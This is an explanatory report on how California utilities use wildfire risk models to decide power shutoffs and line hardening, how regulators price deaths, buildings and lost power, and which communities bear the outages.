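# Who loses power first: the distribution of harm when risk models guide wildfire shutoffs and grid upgrades

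## How utilities choose which lines to switch off and which to rebuild

A Public Safety Power Shutoff (shutoff) is a planned outage in which an electric utility switches off some of its lines in dry, windy weather so that they cannot start a fire. California utilities began the practice in 2013 and have used it far more than utilities in the rest of the United States. They also rebuild lines to start fewer fires, which the industry calls hardening, mainly by burying them or fitting insulated wire. For both choices, utilities use computer models that estimate how likely a line is to start a fire and how much damage the fire would do. Utility staff then decide whose power to shut off that week and whose lines to rebuild over the decade.

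### Wind, wires and circuits

Wind can blow branches or debris into a live wire, or bring the wire down, sending sparks into dry grass. The same wind then spreads the fire. California law makes utilities pay for the damage when their equipment starts a fire (Vilgalys, 2023, *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*). These costs drove Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies most of northern and central California, into bankruptcy in 2019.

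Utilities decide and record most shutoffs by circuit, a stretch of the local distribution network fed from one point. Vilgalys mapped 5,411 circuits of the state's three largest investor-owned utilities and found shutoffs on about a fifth of them between 2013 and 2021. Electricity flows outward along a circuit, so switching it off near the source cuts power to everything beyond. A town in a sheltered valley can lose power because its only supply line crosses a windy ridge. Switching off a transmission line, one of the high-voltage lines that feed the circuits, has the same effect on a larger scale.

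Utilities can reduce the number of customers who lose power outside the dangerous area. Extra switches let them isolate the dangerous section of a circuit, and temporary generators can power neighborhoods supplied through that section. In a shutoff on July 15, 2026, PG&E cut off 5,186 customers and, by its own count, used such measures to spare about 22,784 others (*Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission*, 2026).

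### Two decisions on different clocks

A utility decides on a shutoff within days and makes the last of those decisions within hours, but hardening its lines takes years. PG&E's *Your guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2025) lists stronger poles and covered wire on more than 1,400 miles of overhead line, and a program to bury around 10,000 miles more in and near high-risk areas.

Which lines a utility rebuilds largely determines how often it shuts off power later. PG&E's shutoff test covers only areas with overhead distribution lines, so it excludes buried lines. Covered wire and newer equipment lower the estimated chance of a fire more gradually, because they cause fewer outages in high wind and PG&E updates its models each year with the latest outages. If inspectors have flagged a dangerous tree or a faulty part and nobody has dealt with it, PG&E raises the estimated risk for that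 spot, which makes a shutoff more likely. A rebuilt line still loses power if high wind leads PG&E to shut off an older line that feeds it.

In yearly filings such as PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026), state rules require the utility to identify the circuits most at risk of a shutoff in the coming season. It must also report how often it switched each one off in the previous four years and what it is doing to reduce the risk.

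### A shutoff, step by step

Each utility uses its own data and software, but Vilgalys found that the basic elements are similar across the three big companies. PG&E's July 2026 account is the most detailed.

Utilities start planning for a possible shutoff several days ahead, using the weather forecast. PG&E divides its territory into hexagons of 0.7 square kilometers and checks whether each will meet a set of minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 miles per hour, relative humidity below 30 percent, and vegetation drier than certain limits. It counts only hexagons in the high fire-risk area, the mapped zone where a utility's customers may be subject to shutoffs. Utilities can redraw this map, as Southern California Edison did with its own in 2025.

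Where the minimum conditions hold, PG&E turns to machine-learning models that it has trained on 17 years of weather and roughly 650,000 past outages. They estimate the chance of an ignition in two parts:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage)

PG&E combines this with the probability that a fire starting at that place and hour would become catastrophic. The wildfire-modeling company Technosylva also simulates more than 100 million fires a day for PG&E, looking five days ahead.

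PG&E includes a circuit segment in the outage plan if the combined score for its hexagon exceeds 6 on the utility's scale. To account for ignitions that are hard to forecast, such as an animal touching the wire, it can also include a segment based on the simulations alone, if a fire there would spread faster than about 0.4 miles per hour with flames over 10 feet. It can also include a segment because of an unrepaired hazard. PG&E considers a shutoff only if more than 140 hexagons qualify, an area of about 100 square kilometers.

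Once PG&E has a shutoff plan, it uses a tool to compare the plan's benefit with the risk from the outage. The tool calculates the ratio of the two from the simulated fires, the number of customers who would lose power and the minutes they would be without it. The ratio is not binding, and the meteorologist in charge may recommend a shutoff even when the outage is rated the greater danger, because the simulations cover only eight hours of burning and can considerably understate a fire.

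Before a utility switches off a transmission line, the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, also examines whether doing so would endanger supply elsewhere. This review can take several hours, which is one reason the list of affected places changes late.

Notice goes out while all this is under way. PG&E aims to tell emergency agencies and critical facilities 48 to 72 hours ahead and ordinary customers 24 to 48 hours ahead, with another warning in the last few hours. Two groups have a special place in the rules:

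- A medical baseline customer is a California customer enrolled, on a medical practitioner's certificate, in a program for households with medical needs for energy. If such a customer does not respond to a warning, PG&E tries again every hour and may send someone to the door.
- Access and functional needs is a much broader legal category, which takes in disabled, older, low-income and non-English-speaking people. Utilities must file a yearly plan for supporting them through shutoffs.

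The timetable depends on the forecast. In July 2026 the weather changed so fast that PG&E drew up its plan after the 48-to-72-hour window had closed, and 16 of the customers it cut off received no warning.

In the last 12 hours before a possible shutoff, PG&E's meteorologists switch from forecasts to live readings from weather stations, satellites and cameras. The meteorologist in charge briefs a company officer, who decides whether to cut power.

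Restoration begins when the wind drops and the meteorologists give an all-clear. Crews then have to inspect the lines for damage, on foot, by vehicle or from the air, before anyone can switch them back on. After one very large shutoff in October 2020, they had more than 17,000 miles of line to inspect, according to the Sierra Nevada news site YubaNet (2020). PG&E's goal is to finish within 24 hours of the all-clear, and in July 2026 the average was 3.6 hours. The whole outage lasts longer because it includes the wait for the wind to drop. In California's records since 2013, about a third of shutoffs ended within 24 hours and about half took between 24 and 48 hours, according to *Public Safety Power Shutoffs in Wildfire Mitigation Plans* (2025), an overview from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research center.

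### Who decides, and what "first" means

An officer uses the models' output to decide whether to shut off power, but people also exercise judgment much earlier, when they set the cut-off values. PG&E set its minimum conditions partly by studying past fires and partly by testing how many shutoffs different values would produce and how many customers would be affected, so someone had to decide how many were acceptable. PG&E is also a little unclear about how strictly the values apply. Its flowchart shows the power going off if any one of the tests is met, while the accompanying text says that no single threshold requires a shutoff.

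A utility applies the same shutoff tests to every line segment and switches off those that meet them as the dangerous weather arrives, without ranking communities against each other. A place that loses power "first" usually crosses the threshold in weather that leaves its neighbors below it, so it loses power more often. Hardening does involve a queue, because a utility can rebuild only so many miles of line a year.

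Outside forecasts influence shutoff decisions but don't determine them. Vilgalys found that more than 98 percent of shutoffs through 2021 took place during a Red Flag Warning, the National Weather Service's alert for critical fire weather. But in October 2026, PG&E notified roughly 11,000 customers in the San Francisco Bay Area of a possible shutoff, although a Weather Service meteorologist expected no Red Flag Warning for most of the region, according to KQED's *88,000 PG&E Customers Could Lose Power*.

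### The regulators

Two California agencies divide the oversight. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the investor-owned utilities, including what they may charge. According to the CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*, it ruled in 2012 that state law already allowed these utilities to cut power for safety. It also sets the rules on notice and requires a public report after every shutoff, in which the utility must explain why the benefit outweighed the harm. Much of this oversight happens after a shutoff. In October 2025, for instance, the Commission's president wrote to Southern California Edison raising concerns about its shutoff program. Edison replied ten days later and issued an action plan the following May.

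The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a separate state department, reviews utilities' wildfire mitigation plans, which describe their hardening work. The Commission then helps decide how much of the cost customers pay. The Commission's shutoff rules do not cover city-owned utilities such as Palo Alto's, and its records do not include their outages.

### How many people lose power

The table adds up the figures Vilgalys compiled for the three large utilities. Customer minutes interrupted are the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes they are without it.

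| Year | Circuit shutoffs | Customers cut off, repeats included | Customer minutes interrupted (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | 179 | 0.08 |
| 2014 | 6 | 884 | 0.7 |
| 2017 | 51 | 17,111 | 40.5 |
| 2018 | 70 | 68,360 | 155 |
| 2019 | 1,922 | 2,229,999 | 7,101 |
| 2020 | 2,281 | 974,796 | 2,005 |
| 2021 | 341 | 197,320 | 546 |

The customer column counts each time a customer lost power. A household that lost power four times in 2019 is counted four times, so the 2.2 million figure overstates how many different customers were affected. Each customer is an account, which may represent one person or a family of six. The figures also exclude outages from fast-trip settings, which cut power to a line without warning within a fraction of a second of a fault.

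PG&E accounts for almost nine-tenths of the 2019 peak. The utilities switched off more circuits in 2020 than in 2019, but the number of customers affected fell by more than half because Southern California Edison made many small cuts while PG&E made fewer large ones. The number of customers affected continued to fall, and PG&E counts 1.9 million fewer in 2024 than in 2019. It credits its own work "along with favorable weather conditions", without separating the two.

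The weather was worse in 2026. PG&E carried out its first May shutoff that year, then the one in July, and by mid-October it was planning its second shutoff within a week. About 3,000 customers affected by the earlier one could lose power again, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026). On October 14 the company warned 88,000 customers in 29 counties that they might lose power. The potential outage area included about 5,500 medical baseline customers and six tribal governments, according to the company's statement, *Planned PG&E Public Safety Power Shutoff Event Now Includes 88,000 Customers* (Moreno, 2026). The latest forecast had added about 25,000 customers to the list and removed about 7,300.

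In the end, nearly 70,000 customers lost power (CBS News, *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns*). The forecast improved in the hills east of San Francisco Bay, and PG&E told about 6,300 customers there to expect power back roughly 22 hours earlier than planned (Raguso, 2026, *PG&E expects East Bay power back Friday, not Saturday*).

### Beyond California

Shutoffs have spread but are still uncommon. PNNL found 92 utilities with written shutoff procedures and at least 13 that had used them. By December 2025 it had found three shutoffs in Oregon since 2022 and one or two each in Washington, Utah, Colorado and Idaho. Liability seems to be part of the reason for this spread too. Xcel Energy had no shutoff plan in Colorado until after the Marshall Fire of December 2021, for which it was partly liable. In Canada, FortisAlberta has adopted a shutoff policy,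 and in South Australia the main distributor, SA Power Networks, can cut supply in extreme bushfire weather.

California is still the only US state with a complete public database of its investor-owned utilities' shutoffs. In other states, the only evidence is often press coverage or a line on a company's website, which is not enough to show who lost power and how often. Most of what researchers know about the distribution of harm therefore comes from California, with its particular winds, liability law and three very large utilities.

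## What a risk score counts, and the value judgments inside it

A risk score is the probability that a line starts a fire, multiplied by the expected damage if it does. Engineers can check the probability against records of past outages and ignitions. Damage is harder to put into one number, because a fire kills people, burns houses and knocks out power, and these have no common unit. Somebody has to decide how many burned houses are as bad as a death, and how many hours without power are as bad as a burned house. Those decisions change how a utility ranks places, even when the fire stays the same.

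### From a fuse to a ranking

PG&E's shutoff models look a few days ahead. For work that takes years, such as hardening, its planners use a separate Wildfire Distribution Risk Model. The formula for version 4, which PG&E built for its 2026 wildfire plan, appears in PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024):

Risk = P(ignition) × consequence

PG&E splits the ignition probability into two parts, as it does for shutoffs. Here, though, the probability covers a whole fire season, from June 1 to November 30, so the model doesn't help PG&E decide how to respond to wind on a particular day.

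PG&E estimates outages with 23 models, one for each cause. Fourteen cover failing equipment, such as a fuse or a leaking transformer, and produce an estimate for each piece of equipment. The other nine cover things that touch the lines, including squirrels, balloons and tree trunks, and produce an estimate for each 100-meter square of a grid. Another model estimates how likely each kind of outage is to start a fire.

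To calculate the consequence of a fire, PG&E combines Technosylva's simulated fires with records of real ones and data on fuel, terrain and dry winds. It uses these to estimate acres burned, buildings damaged and probable deaths for each square. PG&E adjusts the three estimates for how hard it would be to evacuate people and fight the fire, then uses a formula to combine them into a single consequence value.

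The last step is to add up the risk along each circuit segment. If two segments run through the same square, each gets half of the square's risk. PG&E divides each segment's total by its miles of overhead line and ranks the segments by the result. Its planners then adjust the order for budgets, crews and promises to regulators.

Earlier versions were much cruder. In 2019 PG&E still used a spreadsheet that scored whole circuits and segments. PG&E's *2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Overview* (2021) describes the first version to use a 100-meter grid. That version had only two ignition models, one for vegetation and one for the wires, and covered only the districts the state had mapped as having a high fire threat.

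Each revision has changed which places rank as riskiest. About 10,000 miles of line carried 80 percent of the risk in those districts in version 3, compared with more than 14,000 miles in version 4. El Dorado County, in the Sierra Nevada foothills, dominated the version 3 ranking. It still came first in version 4, but several other counties were close behind, and Sonoma and Fresno had risen noticeably. The western Sierra moved down the ranking and the coastal mountains moved up. PG&E attributes most of these changes to the consequence half of the formula, and in large part to the new adjustments for evacuation and firefighting.

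PG&E maintains that work plans based on an older version of its risk model do not become outdated when a new version appears. That is reasonable for a line that ranks near the top in both versions, but a town in the coastal mountains that ranked low in version 3 might have had safer lines by now if PG&E had planned with version 4.

### Scoring in points

The formula that turns acres, buildings and deaths into one value is a multi-attribute value function. The CPUC adopted this method in December 2018, as part of a settlement, and each large utility built its own version. The utility makes three choices for each kind of harm:

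- It sets a range, from zero to roughly the worst outcome it can foresee.
- It chooses a scaling curve, which converts any outcome in that range to a score between 0 and 100. A straight line counts every additional death the same, while an upward-bending curve counts the later ones more.
- It assigns a weight, as a percentage. Safety had to have at least 40 percent.

CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) includes an example by Commission staff in which an accident kills 20 people, causes 500 million customer minutes of interruption and costs $1 billion. (The staff wrote 500 minutes, but their arithmetic works only with 500 million.) The last column of the table shows the dollar value of the same accident under the method that replaced the points.

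| Harm | Amount | Top of range | Score out of 100 | Weight | Points | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 10 | $200 million |
| Customer minutes interrupted | 500 million | 2 billion | 25 | 25% | 6.25 | $1.25 billion |
| Financial loss | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | $1 billion |
| Total | | | | | 28.75 | $2.45 billion |

The points imply a dollar value for a human life that nobody wrote down. Each death adds half a point and each $1 billion adds 12.5 points, so a death counts the same as $40 million. If the utility lowered the top of the safety range from 100 deaths to 50, the 20 deaths would score 20 points and the value of a life would double to $80 million, even though the weights stayed the same.

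The staff calculated that recent utility filings implied a price of about $100 million per life, roughly ten times the figures that government agencies publish. That price made some safety projects look far more worthwhile than they otherwise would have. The points also allowed a utility to rank projects by points gained per dollar spent, but not to tell whether even the best of them was worth the money.

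### Scoring in dollars

In December 2022 the CPUC replaced point-based risk scores with dollar values. Utilities now multiply the amount of each kind of harm by a standard price and divide a project's benefit by its cost. At those prices, a project with a ratio above 1 is worth more than it costs.

In the staff's example, switching from points to dollars cuts deaths' share of the score from 35 percent to 8 percent and raises lost power's share from 22 percent to 51 percent. The staff chose these figures for illustration, so the size of the shift means little, but the shares would move in the same direction for any utility that had been using a very high implied price for a life.

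Southern California Edison opposed the new method, arguing among other things that putting a specific value on life raises ethical issues. The CPUC replied that the old function had also valued lives, only less openly, which seems right. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that supported the change, made the more awkward point that the dollar method can't include a harm until someone finds a price for it, whereas the old function could. The CPUC conceded this and expected the parties to agree on reasonable values, but the wait for a value for wildfire smoke has been long.

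Utilities must rank projects by this ratio, but they may choose lower-ranked ones if they explain why. The new method was also slow to reach the wildfire rankings, because the Commission left the wildfire mitigation plans to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. When PG&E approved version 4 of its model in January 2024, the model still used a revised version of the old points function. The company filed its first risk assessment in dollars four months later.

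### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The dollar method is still in force, and the Commission has amended it twice. In May 2024 it changed the rules on scaling curves. CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) requires utilities to present consequences as a range of outcomes with probabilities, because single numbers don't show rare disasters. It also addressed risk tolerance, meaning how much risk customers would accept given the cost of removing it. The Commission found that the utilities' proposals only imply a level of tolerance, and that this level does not reflect the preferences of ratepayers or of Californians in general. It left setting a standard to a later proceeding.

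CPUC opened that proceeding in April 2026 with its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026). Cost was one of the main reasons. At the end of 2024, wildfire work made up 14 to 19 percent of a typical household's bill from the three large electric utilities. The questions in CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), issued in July, include whether all utilities should calculate the ratio in the same way, whether a project should need a ratio of at least 1, and whether affordability should affect how much risk is acceptable. A proposed decision on the ratio is due in the second quarter of 2027, and one on risk tolerance is due in the last quarter.

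The commissioner also determined that no environmental and social justice issues had come up so far. But the method raises several, because almost every price in it favors some communities over others.

### The price of a life

The standard price of a death comes from the US Department of Transportation and was $11.8 million for 2021. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. A utility may use a different figure if it justifies the choice and stays within a range published by the Department of Health and Human Services, which ran from $5.4 million to $17.5 million in 2021. At a workshop in April 2024, PG&E (2024) presented a preliminary figure of $15.23 million, which it had adjusted for California's prices and wages. PG&E counts a serious injury as a quarter of a death.

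A higher price on a life raises the priority of places where a fire would trap people, such as a dense town in a canyon, and lowers the priority of places where a fire would mostly burn empty cabins or cause long outages. PG&E's wage adjustment doesn't change the order, because it raises the price equally across the territory. A separate adjustment for each county would push poor counties down the list, since people with less money pay less to avoid risk.

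### Buildings, or what they would sell for

Version 4 predicts the number of buildings damaged. A planner could instead use their market value, and the two measures can rank fires in opposite order. If one fire would destroy 200 houses worth $300,000 each and another would destroy 50 houses worth $1.5 million each, the first is four times as bad by number, but the second is worse by value, at $75 million against $60 million.

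Scoring risk by the market value of buildings ranks expensive coastal suburbs higher and mobile-home parks lower. Counting buildings, or pricing them all at the same average, has the opposite effect. But counting treats the loss of an insured second home as equal to the loss of a family's only home, even if that home is uninsured.

### How long the fire burns

PG&E's model simulated each fire for eight hours in version 3 and simulates it for 24 hours in version 4. The difference matters most for remote lines. A fire that starts deep in a forest might need ten hours to reach a town, so an eight-hour simulation ends when only trees have burned. Longer simulations move remote lines up the risk ranking, closer to the lines that run right beside houses. PG&E lists the longer simulations among the reasons its map changed, but doesn't say how much of the change they caused.

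PG&E's shutoff simulations still stopped at eight hours in July 2026, so a remote line could rank high on the list of lines to bury but look fairly harmless in the comparison PG&E makes before a shutoff.

### Getting out, and breathing the smoke

The evacuation adjustment raises the score of places that are hard to leave, and the firefighting adjustment raises the score of places where crews would struggle to contain the fire. Both should raise the scores of remote communities on steep ground with few roads. Before version 4, PG&E's model did not directly account for either difficulty, so a village with one road out could score the same as a suburb with six.

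The three estimates that make up the consequence still omit smoke. People harmed by smoke may live a hundred miles from the line and have no connection with the utility's high fire-risk area. If the estimates included smoke, lines in large forests upwind of cities and farming valleys would rank higher, and lines in light grass, where fires burn out quickly, would probably rank lower.

One obstacle to counting harm from smoke is the lack of a dollar value for it. The CPUC's staff considered the standard value of a life poorly suited to smoke injuries and proposed that utilities use research-based estimates for the time being. The CPUC also ordered each large utility to run a pilot study on equity, which must examine whether smoke falls disproportionately on disadvantaged communities. PG&E wanted to limit that question to smoke from fires that utilities cause in their own territory, and said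 it was not the right body to study the health effects. Energy and Environmental Economics, a consulting firm that reviewed version 4 for PG&E, nevertheless advised the company to consider adding air quality and health.

### Aversion to catastrophe

Most people would rather see 20 small fires that kill one person each than one fire that kills 20. A utility can build that preference into its score with the scaling curve. PG&E proposed a curve made of three straight pieces, each steeper than the last:

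| Deaths in one event | Customer minutes interrupted | Financial loss | Each extra unit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Up to 100 million | Up to $10 million | 1 time |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million to 1 billion | $10 million to $1 billion | 2 times |
| Over 10 | Over 1 billion | Over $1 billion | 7.5 times |

A fire that kills 20 people then counts as 94 deaths: one for the first, 18 for the next nine, and 75 for the last ten. Twenty separate fires that kill one person each count as only 20 deaths in total. The curve therefore raises the ranking of places where a single fire could destroy a town and lowers the ranking of scattered settlements where fires are frequent but small.

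PG&E took the multipliers from insurance markets. Its catastrophe bond of August 2018, which paid investors to take on part of its wildfire losses, had cost 7.5 times the expected loss. In its application a month after the workshop, PG&E (2024) described the curve as an objective way to represent society's preferences. But a bond price reflects what investors demand for bearing a utility's financial losses. It is weak evidence of how Californians would weigh one large disaster against many small ones, and there is no obvious reason to apply the same multiplier to deaths.

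The curve also undoes part of the 2022 reform. Beyond the tenth death, PG&E in effect values each additional life at about $114 million, more than the implied price the Commission had set out to remove. PG&E reasonably argues that models tend to underestimate extreme events, so a margin for the unknown is prudent. A July 2025 draft of CPUC's *Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2025) includes a safeguard under which a utility that has already modeled rare disasters statistically, and still wants to use a bent curve, must also show the results with a straight line.

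In its preliminary figures for 2027, PG&E put its total wildfire risk, including the harm from shutoffs and fast-trip settings, at $5.1 billion with a straight line and $9.7 billion with the bent curve. Lost power made up 83 percent of the total with the straight line and 59 percent with the curve. Switching to the curve raised the dollar value of financial losses fivefold and of deaths threefold, but that of lost power by only about a third.

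The curve would not add weight to outages on small circuits. Its multiplier rises only after an outage reaches 100 million customer minutes, equivalent to about 55,000 customers losing power for 30 hours. PG&E presented the curve for its rate filing. If anyone used it to decide on shutoffs circuit by circuit, it would increase the weight given to a large fire but not the weight given to the outage.

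### What an hour without power is worth

The value of lost load is the dollar value assigned to a unit of electricity that customers wanted but did not receive. California's utilities express it per customer minute. The standard source is the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The calculator draws on surveys in which customers report what an outage costs them or what they would pay to avoid one.

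PG&E entered its own customer data and got very different answers for different customers. The table converts its 2024 figures to a 30-hour outage.

| Type of customer | Price per minute | Price of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Household | $0.06 | $108 |
| Small business | $9.99 | $17,982 |
| Medium or large business | $77.89 | $140,202 |
| Average of all customers | $3.17 | $5,706 |

With separate prices, one large business would count as much as about 1,300 households. Shutoffs would shift toward residential areas, and reliability spending toward business districts. PG&E warned of "significant, unintended consequences" and used the average price for everyone.

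Using the average helps circuits that serve only homes, since it raises the price assigned to their outages about fiftyfold. But households make up 89 percent of PG&E's accounts and contribute less than 2 percent of that average. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from medium and large businesses, which are 3 percent of accounts. If businesses reported smaller losses in the next survey, the official cost of a home outage would fall too.

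Even among households, the surveys can understate how much poorer ones need power, because people with little money cannot offer much to avoid an outage. The calculator takes household income into account, so pricing outages separately for each neighborhood would assign a lower cost to outages in poor neighborhoods.

The most serious criticism concerns the length of outages. The Commission's staff acknowledged that the calculator could not accurately estimate the cost of outages longer than 16 hours. PG&E based its price on an average interruption of two hours and took outage timing from records of unplanned outages. About two-thirds of California's shutoffs have lasted longer than a day. Multiplying that price by 30 hours treats every hour as equally harmful. A shop may lose most of its money in the first afternoon, while a household with a backup battery may be harmed only after the battery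 runs out.

Although the CPUC accepted that the calculator has limits for shutoffs, it required utilities to use it as a first step unless they could justify an alternative. Previously, the utilities had counted every customer minute equally, regardless of the length of the outage or the type of customer. The Commission also told them to help with a new version of the calculator that would cover interruptions of up to 24 hours. For longer or repeated outages, it referred to a separate laboratory project in the Midwest that might eventually have a Californian equivalent.

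### Counting customers equally, or by need

A customer minute counts the same for a vacation cabin as for a house where somebody depends on a ventilator. An advantage of counting this way is that nobody has to rank other people's needs. But it measures only exposure (how often and how long people lose power), not vulnerability (how much an outage harms them).

PG&E has added a partial correction. It studied large American blackouts, including the 2003 Northeast and 2021 Texas blackouts, and estimated an average of six deaths, or the equivalent in injuries, per billion customer minutes. It applies this rate to outages of eight hours or more. At the dollar value PG&E assigns to a life, that adds about nine cents to each customer minute, or 3 percent of the $3.17.

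The estimate is rough because several of the blackouts came with hurricanes or extreme cold, which also kill people in other ways, a limitation PG&E acknowledges. The bigger problem for judging who bears the harm is that the rate is an average. It adds the same nine cents for every customer, so a circuit with many frail residents gets no more protection than one with none. Weighting by need would raise the calculated cost of shutting off power to places with many older, disabled or poor residents. It would make the most difference if, as some evidence suggests, long outages fall more heavily on poorer circuits. Version 4 of the planning model has no such weighting, but PG&E intends to develop a feature for vulnerable communities.

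### How the utilities price a shutoff

For years utilities treated shutoffs only as a way to reduce risk. Since 2021 the Commission has required them to count shutoffs as a risk as well, so each company needs a formula for the harm shutoffs cause.

PG&E's shutoff tool still counted customer minutes in July 2026. The $3.17 price comes from the company's 2024 rate filing. PG&E has promised to review its use of an average when the new calculator is ready.

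Southern California Edison has used one fixed outage duration for every circuit in its post-event reports. This is simple and avoids guessing when the wind will drop, but it understates the harm where outages last longest and overstates it where crews can restore power quickly. Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) have adjusted their figures for vulnerable customers, while PG&E's count of minutes has no such adjustment.

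The move to dollars may have changed these formulas, because an adjustment that made sense as a multiplier on a points score may not make sense in dollars. SoCalGas and SDG&E's *Risk Quantification Framework* (2025) replaced the points function with the cost-benefit approach for both companies, and Edison was due to follow in 2026.

### Two circuits

An invented example shows how these choices combine. Two circuits, one with 4,000 customers and the other with 300, each carry an expected fire loss of $1 million in the coming storm. A shutoff would last 30 hours on either, and the utility prices lost power at $10 per customer-hour. It switches off a circuit if the expected fire loss exceeds the cost of the outage.

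- Large circuit: 4,000 × 30 × $10 = $1.2 million, so the power stays on.
- Small circuit: 300 × 30 × $10 = $90,000, so the power goes off.

The two circuits have the same fire risk, but only the small one loses power. That result holds for any price between about $8 and $111 per customer-hour. PG&E's 2024 figures fall outside this range: at its household price of $3.60 an hour, both circuits would lose power, and at its average of $190, both would stay on. If the outage were assumed to last a fixed 24 hours instead of 30, it would cost $960,000 on the large circuit, which would then lose power too.

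Now suppose that 20 of the small circuit's customers depend on medical devices. To keep the power on, the utility would have to count each of them about 153 times:

(280 + 20 × 153) × 30 × $10 ≈ $1 million

No regulator is likely to approve a multiplier of 153, but the weight seems much less extreme when expressed as harm to health. At that weight, 30 hours without power counts as about $46,000 of harm to each of the 20 customers. That equals a 1-in-330 chance of death at PG&E's value of a life, and is almost exactly what PG&E's method assigns to one minor injury. If the utility expected the shutoff to cause each of these customers a minor injury and added that to the ordinary cost of the outage, the total would be just over $1 million and the power would stay on. Much of the weight's apparent excess comes from applying it to an outage cost that includes no medical harm.

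The utility has a good defense for shutting off the small circuit. Doing so harms 300 customers, while shutting off the large one would harm 4,000, and a rule that ignored this difference would cause more suffering overall. The shutoff also protects the customers who lose power. If the fire would burn only their own property, each customer on the small circuit avoids an expected loss of about $3,300 in return for an outage priced at $300, so most of them might well choose the shutoff themselves. On the large circuit, each customer would avoid an expected loss of only $250 for the same $300 outage.

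The reply depends on where the fire would go. If the small circuit crosses a ridge above a larger town, most of the $1 million in losses may be houses in the town, and the 300 customers lose power to protect it. The score is the same whether the houses are theirs or the town's, because it adds up the losses without recording whose they are. The calculation also treats each storm separately, so a fifth outage on the small circuit in one autumn still costs $90,000, the same as the first.

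## Which communities are shut off, and compared with whom

California's shutoff records are good enough to measure exposure (how often, and for how long, a community loses power), and several researchers have used them to study whether poorer places lose power more. Two teams found that shutoffs mostly reach places that are better off than the rest of the state, while Vilgalys found that two of the three big utilities shut off their poorer circuits more often than their richer ones. These findings can both be right because the answer depends on the comparison group, the population that researchers compare with the people who lose power.

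### The whole state, or only the places that can burn

Figures in PSE Healthy Energy's *Mapping Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2023) show that the choice of comparison group can create a large gap by itself. The research institute matched shutoffs by California's six investor-owned utilities to census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. California generally labels a tract disadvantaged if it scores in the worst quarter on CalEnviroScreen, a state index of pollution, health and poverty. About a quarter of the tracts these utilities serve have the label, but only 3 percent of the labeled tracts lie in a district with a high fire threat. About 20 percent of all the tracts the utilities serve lie at least partly in such a district, and three-quarters of that group have had a shutoff.

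The table applies those percentages to 1,000 tracts. It assumes that utilities treat both kinds of tract the same inside the fire-threat districts, which is roughly what PSE found, and it leaves out shutoffs elsewhere.

| | Disadvantaged tracts | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 750 |
| In a fire-threat district | about 8 | about 192 |
| Had a shutoff | about 6 | about 144 |
| Share of all tracts that had a shutoff | 2% | 19% |
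| Share within fire-threat districts | 75% | 75% |

Disadvantaged tracts look more than eight times safer from shutoffs when compared with the whole state, but no safer when compared with other fire-prone tracts. The statewide comparison is the right one for asking which Californians bear the burden of shutoffs. Testing whether a utility treats similar places alike requires comparing only places where a shutoff is possible.

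City-owned utilities also complicate the statewide figures. Almost 40 percent of California's disadvantaged tracts get their power from utilities that don't report shutoffs to the state, and half of all such tracts are in Los Angeles County. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power does not carry out preemptive shutoffs because it decided they would do its customers more harm than good, according to the California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Utility Wildfire Preparedness and Response* (2025). Its customers therefore avoid shutoffs partly because of a policy, and a study that counts them as "unaffected" makes the people who lose power look richer by comparison.

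### Compared with the rest of California

In *Coupling fire and energy in the Anthropocene*, Ptak, Radil and colleagues (2024) studied PG&E's shutoffs in 2019, the worst year on record. They overlaid PG&E's maps of the shutoff areas on census block groups, the smallest areas for which the census publishes data on income and language. They counted a block group as affected if any part of it fell within a shutoff area. The affected block groups had 5.9 million residents, 15 percent of the state's population.

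The team then repeated the comparison within Butte County, in the northern Sierra foothills, where the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E's shutoff zones covered 63 percent of the county's population. The figures below are percentages of residents or households.

| | California, in shutoff zones | California, outside | Butte County, in shutoff zones | Butte County, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
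| Aged 65 or over | 18.0 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 13.9 |
| Hispanic | 20.9 | 39.2 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| White | 69.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Limited English | 4.6 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Income over $100,000 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 19.9 | 23.1 |
| No internet | 10.0 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |

The share of households in poverty was also lower inside the shutoff zones than outside them, by 18.5 percentage points statewide and 16.5 in Butte. The direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper's poverty rate for households outside the zones, 46 percent, looks far too high. PSE found that only 31 percent of Californian households live below twice the poverty line.

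Several of the patterns change with the scale of the map. Statewide, the shutoff zones had more white residents and more high earners. In Butte, the racial difference disappeared and high earners were slightly less common inside the zones, though the gap was only about three points and is based on 197 block groups. The statewide comparison is between valley cities and a mix of San Francisco Bay suburbs and mountain towns. It apparently also includes the city of Los Angeles, because the team removed only the territories of Southern California Edison and SDG&E, two utilities that had not published usable maps for 2019. The Butte analysis compares foothill towns with their neighbors, which removes the surplus of high earners but leaves the poverty gap almost as wide as it is statewide.

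The method also records only whether a place lost power in 2019, so a suburb that lost power once counts the same as a mountain town that lost it five times.

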